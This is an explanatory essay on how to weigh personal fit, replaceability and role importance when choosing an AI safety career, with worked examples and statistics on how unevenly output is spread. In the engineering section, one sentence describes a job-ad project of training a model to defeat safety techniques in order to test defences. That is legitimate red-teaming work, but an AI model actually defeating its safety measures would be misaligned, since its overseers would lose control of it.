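# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing an AI safety role

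## The roles, and what it means to suit one

Personal fit is how well a person would do a job compared with the others who might take it. Comparative advantage is about who should take which job when a group has several jobs to fill. Both ideas come up often in AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, because it needs very different kinds of work and few people would do all of them equally well.

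The risks vary too. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an introduction by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, small groups that use AI to gain unprecedented power, easier access to weapons such as engineered pathogens, and war between great powers. Other people worry more about present harms, such as bias or the treatment of the workers who train the models. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, a news report from August 2026, describes the field as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. So two people can rate the same role very differently even before considering who would be good at it.

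### What people in each role do

Technical researchers work at AI companies, in universities or in independent nonprofits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. They pick a question about how AI systems behave, design and run experiments, and write up the results. *What is it like doing AI safety work?* describes a typical day for one researcher, Scott Emmons. He reads papers first thing in the morning, meets with collaborators, does some email, attends his lab's weekly meeting, codes for a few hours and then does administration. Another researcher in the same article warns against writing code just because it is fun and feels productive. Avoiding this is part of what people in the field call research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and to scope and prioritise research without constant guidance.

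Engineers build the software that experiments run on, train and test models, and put safeguards into products. Their work overlaps heavily with research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertises for alignment research engineers and scientists together (alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend). According to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, one sample project in the advertisement is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then see how well the existing defences hold. Some engineers specialise in information security and protect models and data from theft or tampering.

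Policy work includes legal research, lobbying, compliance work inside AI companies and efforts to get opposing parties to cooperate, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of public material on hiring. In a given week, a policy person might draft a memo, explain a technical issue to an official and sit through a slow bureaucratic process. Some requirements are unrelated to talent. Jobs on American policy usually require living in or near Washington, and jobs on European policy usually require living in Brussels. Certain government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

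Operations staff do the work of running the organisation, such as handling contracts, salaries, recruitment and the shared mailbox. Zurek reports that employers can often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while programme managers usually need experience in it.

Grantmakers decide which projects get money. They read proposals, check them for errors, talk to applicants and compare plans. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the large funder Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety and give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even at the low end, that is more than three million dollars per grantmaker. People seem to disagree about how much experience the job takes. Career guides describe it as a job to grow into after years in a field, but Hazell took his post straight after graduate school.

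Field-builders bring other people into the work and help them do it well. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the examples of writing and teaching a course, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers and planning a conference. Many field-builders run fellowships, which are fixed-term training programmes, often about three months with a mentor. Many people enter the field through these programmes.

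The boundaries between these roles are blurry. 80,000 Hours counts grantmaking as a form of field-building, and Zurek finds that field-building and operations overlap heavily and require much the same broad skills. People with those skills are usually called generalists, meaning that they plan, manage and carry out varied work other than research. A role's tasks are therefore a better guide to whether someone would suit it than its title, which may reveal little. Zurek's account is the fullest on most of these roles, but Zurek had spent only four months in the field and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. The account has the least detail on policy, where Zurek found almost no recent public information about what employers want.

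### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count of the field. It gives about 600 full-time equivalents (one equals one person's full working time) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, a total of 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. The author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. This method both undercounts and overcounts. It misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label, and it counts only 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member put the number at about 18. But it counts 25 at a Cambridge institute where one staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

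The figures for AI companies look especially low. The count includes 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports as about 373 people at those three companies plus xAI. Only two or three of them were at xAI. The estimate is more than four times the count, though some of the gap must come from differences in what was counted as safety work, and Mentat complains that Olson's figure lacks a clear definition.

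80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount and puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand". That is probably the best figure to use, though it is only an estimate. Zurek looked for a reliable headcount for 2026 and could not find one. The field is also growing quickly. According to Segye Ilbo, LinkedIn said in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, although LinkedIn's category includes people who build safety features into ordinary products.

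### The vocabulary

Most of the terms for comparing these roles come from 80,000 Hours. Its original career framework included personal fit as a factor, according to *Personal fit*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. 80,000 Hours also has a topic archive titled *Personal fit*, which includes a 2014 interview on the subject and a 2018 article on comparative advantage.

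80,000 Hours has defined personal fit in more than one way. Its current guide, *How to find the right career for you*, describes it as how well a person expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field. An older article, *Personal fit*, defines it more strictly, as the ratio of the person's long-run productivity in the job to the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. An engineer who would complete 1.5 times as many sound experiments as those others has a personal fit of 1.5. The ratio is the better definition to work with because it can serve as a multiplier on the importance of the role and makes the comparison group explicit. The same engineer has a lower fit for a post that attracts only brilliant candidates than for one that attracts middling ones.

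Role value is how much good a typical person who would take a role does in it. If a typical head of operations lets an organisation hire three more researchers, the role value is the good those three do.

Replaceability is how much of a person's contribution the next-best candidate would have made in the same post. If a policy analyst would win ten useful amendments to a law and the runner-up would have won eight, hiring the analyst adds two. 80,000 Hours says the gap between the best and second-best candidates in AI safety is often large, because a post may draw hundreds of applicants but only a few have what the employer wants. This claim seems to rest mainly on conversations with employers, who may overrate their ability to tell candidates apart.

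Career capital is whatever makes a person's later work more effective. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character and savings. A year in a legislator's office, for example, gives a person contacts and knowledge of procedure that help in later policy jobs. A related term is aptitude, which means a kind of skill that people can build in many jobs and use in many others. Running an organisation and evaluating arguments are both aptitudes.

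Absolute advantage means being better at a task than another person. If Ana writes better grant assessments than Ben, she has the absolute advantage in grantmaking. In this setting, people use "comparative advantage" to mean the role a person should take in the best overall arrangement of everyone, which may not be the role they do best. Ana may be better at research than at management and still belong in management, if Ben can do decent research and nobody else can manage. The EA Forum entry treats personal fit as a measure of absolute advantage and says that comparative advantage becomes relevant when people can coordinate.

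Economists had these ideas first. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything with less labour. In 1951, A. D. Roy described workers who differ in two skills and choose whichever occupation pays them more. Boyan Jovanovic's 1979 theory of job matching adds that neither worker nor employer knows how good a match is until the worker has spent time in the job. This logic carries over to AI safety fairly well, except that prices and wages in an ordinary market steer people towards work that others value, whereas pay in AI safety is a poor guide to how much good a role does. For example, 80,000 Hours ranks field-building among the most important paths but notes that the median technical job pays more.

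### A few statistical ideas

A percentile is a rank. Someone at the 90th percentile of programmers is better than 90 in every 100 of them.

The standard deviation measures how far people typically lie from the average. If scores on a test average 100 and have a standard deviation of 15, a person who scores 115 is one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that person is at about the 84th percentile.

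A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. People's heights in inches and in centimetres correlate at 1, and two unrelated quantities correlate at about 0. Predictive validity is psychologists' term for the correlation between a signal available now, such as a test score, and later performance.

Suppose a test has a predictive validity of 0.4, and both scores and performance follow bell curves. The best forecast of performance, counted in standard deviations from the average, is then

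expected performance = 0.4 × test score.

A person who scores one standard deviation above average on the test, at about the 84th percentile, should expect to be 0.4 standard deviations above average in the job, at about the 66th percentile. Roughly one in three people with that score will be below average in the job.

This shrinkage is regression towards the mean, which happens because an unusually good result usually owes something to luck or to circumstances that won't recur. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a student in the top quarter of a graduate class whose top half goes on to academic careers. If that rank carried over exactly, the student would land in the top half of academics, but the real prospects are a little worse because some of the past success may have been luck. The same reasoning should comfort anyone with a bad record, whose prospects are a little better than the record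 suggests.

The last idea is the difference between a normal and a lognormal distribution. Each standard deviation above the middle adds the same amount in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and multiplies by the same amount in a lognormal one. In two invented occupations, the middle person produces 100 units a year. Output in the first is normal and each standard deviation adds 20, so someone two standard deviations up produces 140. Output in the second is lognormal and each standard deviation doubles it, so someone two standard deviations up produces 400. The top tenth of workers produce about 14% of the total in the first occupation and about 28% in the second. People call distributions like the second heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of people produces a large share of the output.

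Personal fit compares a person with the average. In the second occupation, the stars raise the average to about 127, so the median worker has a fit of only 0.79 and nearly two-thirds of workers fall below 1. Some of the difference in output between workers comes from unpredictable luck, so a person choosing a job can use only the foreseeable spread, which is the part of the difference that someone could have predicted beforehand.

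### The choice

A person choosing a role in AI safety has to guess both how much the role matters and how well they would do it. The second guess multiplies the first, so the errors multiply too. Someone who could be wrong by a factor of two about each might be wrong by a factor of four about the result, which could easily reverse a ranking of two jobs.

Because the field is so small, the best role for one person also depends on what others choose. Ten new grantmakers would enlarge the grantmaking workforce by somewhere between a sixth and a third, on Hazell's numbers. They might clear much of the backlog, and an eleventh would then have less to add than the first. But people make these decisions privately and months in advance, so someone considering grantmaking today usually can't tell whether ten others have already chosen it.

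## Weighing a role's importance against how well you would do it

The usual way to combine the two guesses is to multiply them. The reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* is that someone who is twice as good at a role will have about twice the impact in it. This nearly follows from the definitions, which both refer to a typical holder of the role, so

good done = role value × personal fit

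as long as good rises in proportion to productivity. 80,000 Hours applies the same multiplier to career capital:

career capital gained = typical career capital from the role × personal fit.

People who do well at something gain a reputation, money and successful acquaintances, which can help them serve a cause later, even one unrelated to their field. Isabelle Boemeke, for instance, started out as a fashion model and later used her social media following to promote nuclear energy. A bad fit therefore reduces what a person can achieve both in the present job and in later ones.

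According to 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework*, the first version of the framework, from July 2013, compared career paths in the abstract and included only role impact and career capital. 80,000 Hours added personal fit when it extended the framework to individual decisions.

### When multiplying goes wrong

The good someone does in a role doesn't always rise in proportion to their productivity, because some work has to reach a threshold to succeed. A lobbyist who wins 48 of the 51 votes a bill needs has not passed it, and an engineer who closes nine of the ten ways into a server may only have delayed a thief. Multiplying the role's importance by how productive they were would credit both with at least 90% of the full value, which is far too much.

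In other work, adequate performance is enough. An operations manager who runs payroll flawlessly isn't worth two who run it acceptably, because staff only need to be paid once. A fit above 1 adds little there, though a fit far below 1 could still cause serious problems. The same manager might also design the hiring process, where doing twice as well could matter a lot, so it often makes more sense to apply the multiplier to tasks than to whole jobs.

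Teamwork causes a different problem, because a person's productivity depends partly on the people around them. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to drop in the industry rankings after another firm poached them. Finance is very different from AI safety, but AI safety researchers also rely on colleagues, shared code and computing power, so their performance seems likely to drop in a similar way when they move. Someone who did brilliant work under one mentor shouldn't assume they would do as well elsewhere.

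Finally, a few outsized successes may account for almost all the value in a field (the next section looks at how common this is). 80,000 Hours suggests that a person in such a field can roughly ignore middling outcomes and multiply the value of an outsized success by its probability. If someone has a 4% chance of such a success and a typical entrant has a 2% chance, that person's fit is about 2, even though both will probably achieve little. None of this covers people who do net harm in a role, whom a later section discusses.

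### A worked example

Suppose someone is choosing between role A, a research post with a role value of 10, and role B, a policy post with a role value of 4. The units are arbitrary. This person would be 0.6 times as productive as a typical researcher and twice as productive as a typical policy analyst.

Research post: 10 × 0.6 = 6

Policy post: 4 × 2 = 8

The policy post scores higher even though it matters less than half as much. The research post would score higher only if the person's fit for policy were less than 2.5 times their fit for research, because research is rated 10 for importance and policy 4. Here it is about 3.3 times. If the person revised their fit to 0.7 for research and 1.7 for policy, the research post would score higher, by 7 to 6.8.

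For risky options, 80,000 Hours recommends estimating a best and a worst realistic case instead of a single figure. If the person's research fit could be from 0.4 to 0.9, the research post is worth between 4 and 9. If their policy fit could be from 1.2 to 2.5, the policy post is worth between 4.8 and 10. These ranges mostly overlap, so the single estimates of 8 and 6 are only a weak reason to prefer policy.

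The policy post won because the person's fits for the two roles differed by a factor of 3.3, while the role values differed by a factor of only 2.5. With a longer list of options, the ranking will usually depend mostly on whichever of the two varies by the larger ratio. Someone whose options have role values from 8 to 10 and fits from 0.5 to 2 should choose mainly on fit. A versatile person whose fit is between 0.9 and 1.2 for every role, and whose options have role values from 1 to 10, can nearly ignore fit.

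80,000 Hours says that fit often ends up as the most important consideration, because people narrow their options to plausible ones fairly quickly and can then keep learning about fit for years. This is partly a result of the narrowing itself, since once someone has ruled out every unimportant role, the remaining ones can't differ much in importance and the choice has to be based on fit.

### What the next-best hire changes

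So far the example credits the person with everything they would do in the post. But somebody else might have done much of it, so the gain from hiring this person is

gain = role value × (own fit − next-best hire's fit).

The ranking now depends on who else applied:

| Situation | Gain in research post | Gain in policy post |
|---|---|---|
| The next-best hire is average (fit 1) in both | 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4 | 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 |
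| The next-best hire has a fit of 0.5 in research and 1.5 in policy | 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 | 4 × (2 − 1.5) = 2 |
| The research post would stay empty, and the next-best policy hire has a fit of 1.9 | 10 × (0.6 − 0) = 6 | 4 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.4 |

If an average candidate is available for the research post, the person does harm by taking it, and an employer who could tell the candidates apart wouldn't make the offer. But if nobody else would take it, this mediocre researcher adds 15 times as much there as in policy. 80,000 Hours says it would never recommend that someone take a high-impact job they would be bad at. That is a sensible general rule, but the last row looks like an exception, at least if supervising the person doesn't use up more than the 6 units they add.

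### Large hiring rounds

Even when hundreds of people have applied for a job, the runner-up may not be nearly as good as the winner. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a spreadsheet simulation that drew random pools of applicants and recorded the gap between the best and the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, the gap shrank quickly as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a lognormal distribution, the gap widened. A bigger pool has more people close to the top, but it is also more likely to include someone far ahead of everyone else.

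The gap can grow even if ability isn't wildly unequal. It stayed constant when each standard deviation of ability multiplied output by about 1.5, so it grows when the multiplier is any larger.

The author concludes that competition can make the top candidate less replaceable. This is true of the winner's lead in units of output, which the gain formula uses, but in a larger pool the runner-up could also produce a larger share of what the winner would. In a lognormal pool where each standard deviation multiplies output by 2.7, the runner-up would typically produce about 58% as much as the winner among ten candidates and about 70% as much among 100. This is because the top two are on average about 0.54 standard deviations apart in the smaller pool and 0.36 apart in the larger one.

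How much difference you make by taking a role also depends on the number of places. In the lognormal pool, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Fellowships take whole cohorts, so a person who narrowly gets the last place has probably displaced someone almost as good. A charity hires only one head of operations, and that person may have been much better than the next applicant.

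80,000 Hours is very unsure how far the lognormal model fits real jobs. Some evidence suggests that output is normally distributed even among doctors. In practice, people who would be terrible at a job also rarely apply, and the most talented look for something more senior, which could shrink the gap at the top. Employers make mistakes too, and adding random errors to their assessments in the model reduced the chosen candidate's advantage.

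Being the best applicant is also harder in a large pool. Someone two standard deviations above average has only about a 10% chance of being the best of 100 applicants. 80,000 Hours gives the same chance for someone one standard deviation above average in a pool of ten, but the correct figure is about 21%. It still advises applying, because an application usually takes little effort compared with the value of the job, the process is partly random and many people underestimate themselves.

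A little evidence comes from real employers. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* questioned 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. On average, they would have wanted $88,737 to accept their second choice for a junior post instead of their first, and $272,222 to leave the post empty. For a senior post, the figures were $455,278 and $1.45 million. By these averages, the runner-up would have provided about two-thirds of the value of hiring the first choice. The median ratio between the two answers was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which would put the runner-up's share at 80% and 75% respectively.

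These shares are roughly similar to the spreadsheet's, but they are weak evidence about AI safety. The organisers chose attendees with effective altruism's branding and funding in mind, individual answers differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too hard.

The gain formula also leaves out what the runner-up does instead. As 80,000 Hours notes, even a fully replaceable person who takes a role frees someone else to do other useful work. How much that adds depends on how the whole group divides up its roles, which is the subject of comparative advantage.

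### How reliable are estimates of role value?

The worked example assumed role values of 10 and 4. In practice, people most often estimate these values by asking employers what they need. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described the people they find hardest to hire, including great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. These answers are useful, but they mainly measure scarcity. A post that is hard to fill has a weak runner-up or none at all, and the gain formula already accounts for that, so raising the role value because the post is hard to fill counts the same fact twice.

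Employer surveys also give different impressions of how much experience people need. 80,000 Hours concluded that nobody needs ten years of experience or a niche skill set to contribute, and that one to three years of policy experience is plenty for a policy job. BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and found that they most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. MATS, which runs a large research fellowship, describes hiring in the field as hyper-selective, though it presents this as a summary of impressions from interviews. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because BlueDot counts a few impressive projects as a track record.

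Needs change quickly too. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 leaders, and operations tied with management as the skill that most respondents wanted for their own organisations. A year earlier, operations had been near the middle of the list. Web developers were in significant demand in 2016 but among the less wanted by 2018, so someone who trained as one in between would have found less demand for their skills.

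Job advertisements are a check on what leaders say. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. But the number of vacancies is weak evidence of how much good each job does.

Another approach is to ask experts to rate areas of work. *Expert Survey* (2025) multiplied ratings of importance and tractability to score areas of AI research out of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. The scores are close together and seem to rest on very few people. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.70 from nine raters, and testing for cyber capabilities scored 19.13 from four. If one of those four had rated importance a point higher, cyber testing would have scored 20.19 and overtaken monitoring. Even a perfect ranking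 of research areas wouldn't show how much one more researcher would add to each.

Some surveys ask for role values in money. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, should pay to add one person to the community who could get a particular job. Eighteen people answered:

| Job | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
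| AI strategy research | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| Senior AI-related security post in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |
| AI technical safety research | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |

The ranking depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. By the mean, strategy research ranks above technical research, and the government post is worth 3.6 times as much as technical research. Technical research ranks above strategy research by the median and ties with the government post. For each job, the 90th percentile is between 23 and 53 times the 10th percentile, whereas a factor of 2.5 decided the worked example.

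The same survey asked how much money would make up for a recent hire stopping work for three years. The median for a senior hire rose from $1 million in 2017 to $3 million in 2018, while the mean fell slightly. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to change their views much because of these figures, and a follow-up post on the EA Forum, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*, explains why they mislead job seekers. Employers were valuing people who had already worked out, after the search, the training and the months it takes to trust someone. Small organisations can absorb only a few newcomers a year, so they may value their last hire highly and still turn away capable applicants. The post says the figures are most relevant to someone with an offer. After a commenter objected that most of the training and trust-building still lies ahead at that stage, the post conceded that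 the figures are inflated even then.

The wording of the question can affect the estimated value of a hire as much as the job does. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, the average value of a junior hire was about $89,000 compared with the runner-up and $272,000 compared with an empty post. When respondents were asked what it would be worth for a similar person to join the community for life, the answer was about $2 million, or 23 times the lowest figure.

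Estimates this rough can probably distinguish roles that differ in value by a factor of ten or more, especially if several sources agree, but they can't reliably distinguish a role valued at 10 from one valued at 4. Asking more people would reduce random error, but many of these respondents know each other and read the same things, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Which question comes first

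80,000 Hours advises people to find some high-impact paths, then choose among them by fit. Joris (2024), in *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, defends that order. At an event for newcomers to effective altruism, Joris met many people who planned to work on the cause they already cared about, such as climate change or gender equality. They had studied it and felt motivated, so they concluded that they were an excellent fit and that it must be their best option. Joris thinks many of them had overestimated their fit and underestimated how much options differ in importance.

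The best argument for settling a role's importance first comes from Mjreard, a commenter on Joris's post, who says it leaves less room for motivated reasoning. People who want to reach a particular conclusion look for a vague quantity they can claim to know better than anyone else, then rate it as high as the conclusion requires. Fit is especially easy to use this way, because a friend can dispute someone's claim that a problem is neglected but would find it awkward to dispute their claim to be unusually good at working on it.

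Other commenters replied that motivation and experience are part of fit. Amber Dawn pointed out that a climate campaigner who switches to AI safety out of duty must compete for oversubscribed jobs with people who already have expertise and find the subject exciting. David T argued that a good analyst might add little at an excellent organisation, which could have hired someone similar, but might transform a weaker one in a less fashionable field. This is the replaceability argument applied against choosing by importance alone. Lorenzo Buonanno thought people make mistakes in both directions, and noted that hardly anyone tells researchers who study the inner workings of AI models that they chose the subject because they liked it. He also cited Holden Karnofsky's advice to build on one's aptitudes, which a later section covers.

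The reply to these commenters is that motivation is only one part of fit, and each problem has many kinds of jobs. Someone who loves climate policy might be just as good at AI policy. Ardenlk, who works at 80,000 Hours, agreed that interest in an issue raises fit but thought it much too quick to conclude that a person's fit must be highest on that issue.

The order in which people consider a role's importance and their fit for it matters because they discard options after the first question. Someone who could examine every option fully would get the same result either way, since 10 × 0.6 is the same as 0.6 × 10. But a person who shortlisted only roles with a value of at least 5 would have discarded the policy post in the worked example before asking how good they would be at it. A person who kept only roles where they would be above average would have discarded the research post, which is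 a mistake if it would otherwise stay empty.

Because the importance of each role is so uncertain, the first cut should remove only roles that look many times less important than the rest. After that, it makes sense to start with whatever the person has good evidence about. A fluent Mandarin speaker with ten years in diplomacy already knows a lot about their fit and can look for important roles that use that background. A second-year student with no track record knows very little about their fit, so they would do better to list important roles and try some of them.

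## How unequal output is, and how much can be foreseen

In the worked example, one person had a fit of 0.6 for research and 2 for policy. We can expect gaps that large only if people in the same role differ a lot in output and we can predict some of the difference.

### The argument over the bell curve

Psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged this with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They fitted a normal distribution and a power law to each sample and measured how far each was from the data. A power law has an even longer upper tail than a lognormal. In one of their five studies, they counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of their field over nine and a half years. The power law fitted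 better in all 54 fields, with an average misfit score of about 24,000, compared with about 44 trillion for the normal distribution.

The size of that gap is misleading. The count excluded people who had published nothing in those journals, and those it included averaged fewer than two articles each. Since some had far more, a large share must have had exactly one, and a symmetrical curve cannot describe numbers clustered at their minimum. O'Boyle and Aguinis also tried only two distributions, so the power law could fit better than the other without fitting well.

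Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may have come from how performance was measured. They set out seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the distribution of performance. For example, it should reflect what workers do and combine many instances of their behaviour. Some measures in their paper show no long tail, such as the average time call-centre staff take to handle a call and the points basketball players score per minute on court. Players' career totals would look more unequal, because coaches give good players more minutes.

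O'Boyle and Aguinis do have a fair point about the older evidence. Part of its apparent normality arose because employers often told supervisors to make their ratings follow a bell curve, and researchers sometimes trimmed the outliers. The two sides also seem to be measuring different things. Points per minute is closer to a measure of skill, while total points is closer to a measure of what the player contributes to the team. Someone choosing a role cares about the total, but a person with twice the total isn't necessarily twice as skilled.

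*On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) covers five datasets: American scientists' grants from the National Institutes of Health and from the National Science Foundation, the victories of German fighter pilots in the Second World War, and the medals of American Olympic swimmers and of French Olympic fencers. It fits a lognormal, a power law and a thinner-tailed geometric distribution to the more successful people in each dataset. The lognormal fitted best in all five, and the power law never fitted adequately. The geometric distribution also fitted adequately for the fencers and, barely, for the National Science Foundation's grant winners.

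Their method somewhat favours the lognormal, because they compared the three distributions on the widest slice of the data where the lognormal fitted, which isn't necessarily where the other two fit best. But *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) also reports that a lognormal describes researchers' productivity better than the alternatives, including a power law. (The lognormal describes their numbers of co-authors much less well, so two measures of the same careers can have different shapes.) The lognormal therefore looks like the best default for research, though these distributions are hard to tell apart and differ most at extremely rare levels of output, where there is little data.

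Knowing that output in a job is lognormal is little help in a career decision without an estimate of the distribution's width. The usual measure of width is the log standard deviation, written *s*, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. Each standard deviation up the ranking multiplies output by e^*s*. When *s* is 0.1, that is a factor of 1.1, the top 1% produce about 1.3% of the total, and the distribution is nearly indistinguishable from a bell curve. When *s* is 1, the factor is 2.7 and the top 1% produce about 9%.

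### How much the top tenth produce

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd collected figures from many fields. For ordinary jobs, they relied on a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, and report that the top 10% of workers produce 27% of the output in simple jobs, such as delivering mail, and 31% in moderately complex ones, such as cooking. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* rounds this to about a quarter.

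These shares appear to be twice what they should be. Elsewhere in the review, a worker at the 90th percentile of a moderately complex job produces 1.4 times as much as the median worker, and the best worker in 10,000 produces 2.2 times as much. Even if everyone in the top tenth produced 2.2 times the median, they would account for only about 22% of the total. If output follows a bell curve with the spread Daniel and Todd give for these jobs, the top tenth produces 13% of the total in simple jobs and 16% in moderately complex ones, almost exactly half the figures in their table. They say they weren't maximally diligent in checking their spreadsheets.

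The table below uses the recalculated shares for ordinary jobs and Daniel and Todd's figures for everything else.

| Output | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 13% | 1.5% |
| Moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 16% | 1.8% |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Income worldwide, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
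| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by Y Combinator | – | over 80% |

The correction makes research look more different from ordinary work. Daniel and Todd remark that the top 1% produce nearly the same share of output in moderately complex jobs (3.7%) as they do of scientific papers (4.0%). With the corrected figure, their share of papers is more than twice their share of output in those jobs.

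The top 1%'s share also depends on who is in the group. The rows for scientists cover only people who published regularly for at least 20 years. In a more select group, scientists with roughly above-average citations to their papers in *Nature*, the top 1% had 26% of those citations. Daniel and Todd think tails generally get heavier in more elite groups, though they aren't sure how far this holds.

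The way credit is assigned can also make output look more unequal than it is. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) reports that 13% of the science, engineering and medical faculty at Boston University account for 54% of research funding, and that a lognormal distribution with an *s* of 1.4 fits the data reasonably well. But the analysis credits each grant entirely to the professor who leads it, even when the money supports colleagues.

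### Where long tails come from

Output is unequal partly because the effects of different abilities multiply. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. If these abilities multiply, someone who is 25% better at each produces about six times as much, compared with only 25% more if they add.

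Shockley offered this as speculation. Daniel and Todd cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which traits such as intelligence and motivation predicted job performance better when added than when multiplied, but they note that research on this question mostly concerns ordinary jobs. Multiplying a couple of abilities also isn't enough to produce a long tail. If output were the product of two independent abilities that each varied as much as IQ scores do, the top 1% of people would still produce less than 2% of the total.

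A related source of unequal output is work that fails if any step fails. An engineer who gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes the job about 60% of the time, while one who gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only about 35% of the time. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Even an engineer who made no mistakes would complete the job only about 1.7 times as often as the first, so there is a limit to how much better anyone can do at a single job like this.

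Output also becomes more unequal when one person's work can serve everybody. Every AI company could adopt the same good safety technique, so the second-best technique may be worth little. An operations manager, by contrast, usually runs payroll for only one organisation.

Another factor is cumulative advantage, in which success brings money, attention and collaborators that make further success easier. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. The winners later received more than twice as much funding, though the two groups must have been almost equally good at the start. For the same reason, an AI safety researcher who narrowly wins a fellowship place may later have a far better record than the runner-up.

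Finally, a long tail can come from luck alone. A lottery makes its players extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) say in *The fair reward problem* that people very commonly confuse luck with skill, and tend to credit skill when they win and blame bad luck when they lose.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that luck can make the most successful people a worse bet than the moderately successful. An invented example shows how. Suppose half the researchers in a field work steadily, with yearly scores that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 2. The other half pursue long shots, and their scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 6. Almost everyone who scores above 20 is pursuing long shots, because a steady researcher would have to be five standard deviations above average to get there. So the best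 forecast for next year is about 8 for someone who scored 20 and about 9.4 for someone who scored 12, since most people who score 12 are steady researchers.

This reversal happens only when people differ in how much luck affects their results. If luck affected everyone equally, a higher score would always be a better sign, despite regression towards the mean. AI safety researchers probably do differ in this way, because some take on speculative projects and some happen to work where a large company will notice and publicise what they do. One famous paper is therefore weaker evidence of fit than several good ones.

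### How much of the difference lasts

Science has the most evidence on how much of the spread in past output comes from stable differences between people. Daniel and Todd describe a 2016 model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists. In the model, a paper's citations equal luck multiplied by a factor that stays constant for each author.

How often a single paper is cited depends mostly on luck. The fitted values imply that the author's factor explains only about 18% of the variance in the logarithm of citations. Over a career of many papers, luck largely averages out, and most of the variance in total citations comes from differences in authors' factors and in how many papers they wrote. But it takes a long time to learn someone's factor. When Sinatra and colleagues used the first 20 papers to predict a standard citation index for scientists who wrote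 more than 70, the forecast was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of them.

*Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty* (Sorzano and Pueche-Granados, 2026) also finds, from large-scale publication data, that scientists' past performance is a meaningful but imperfect predictor of their future output.

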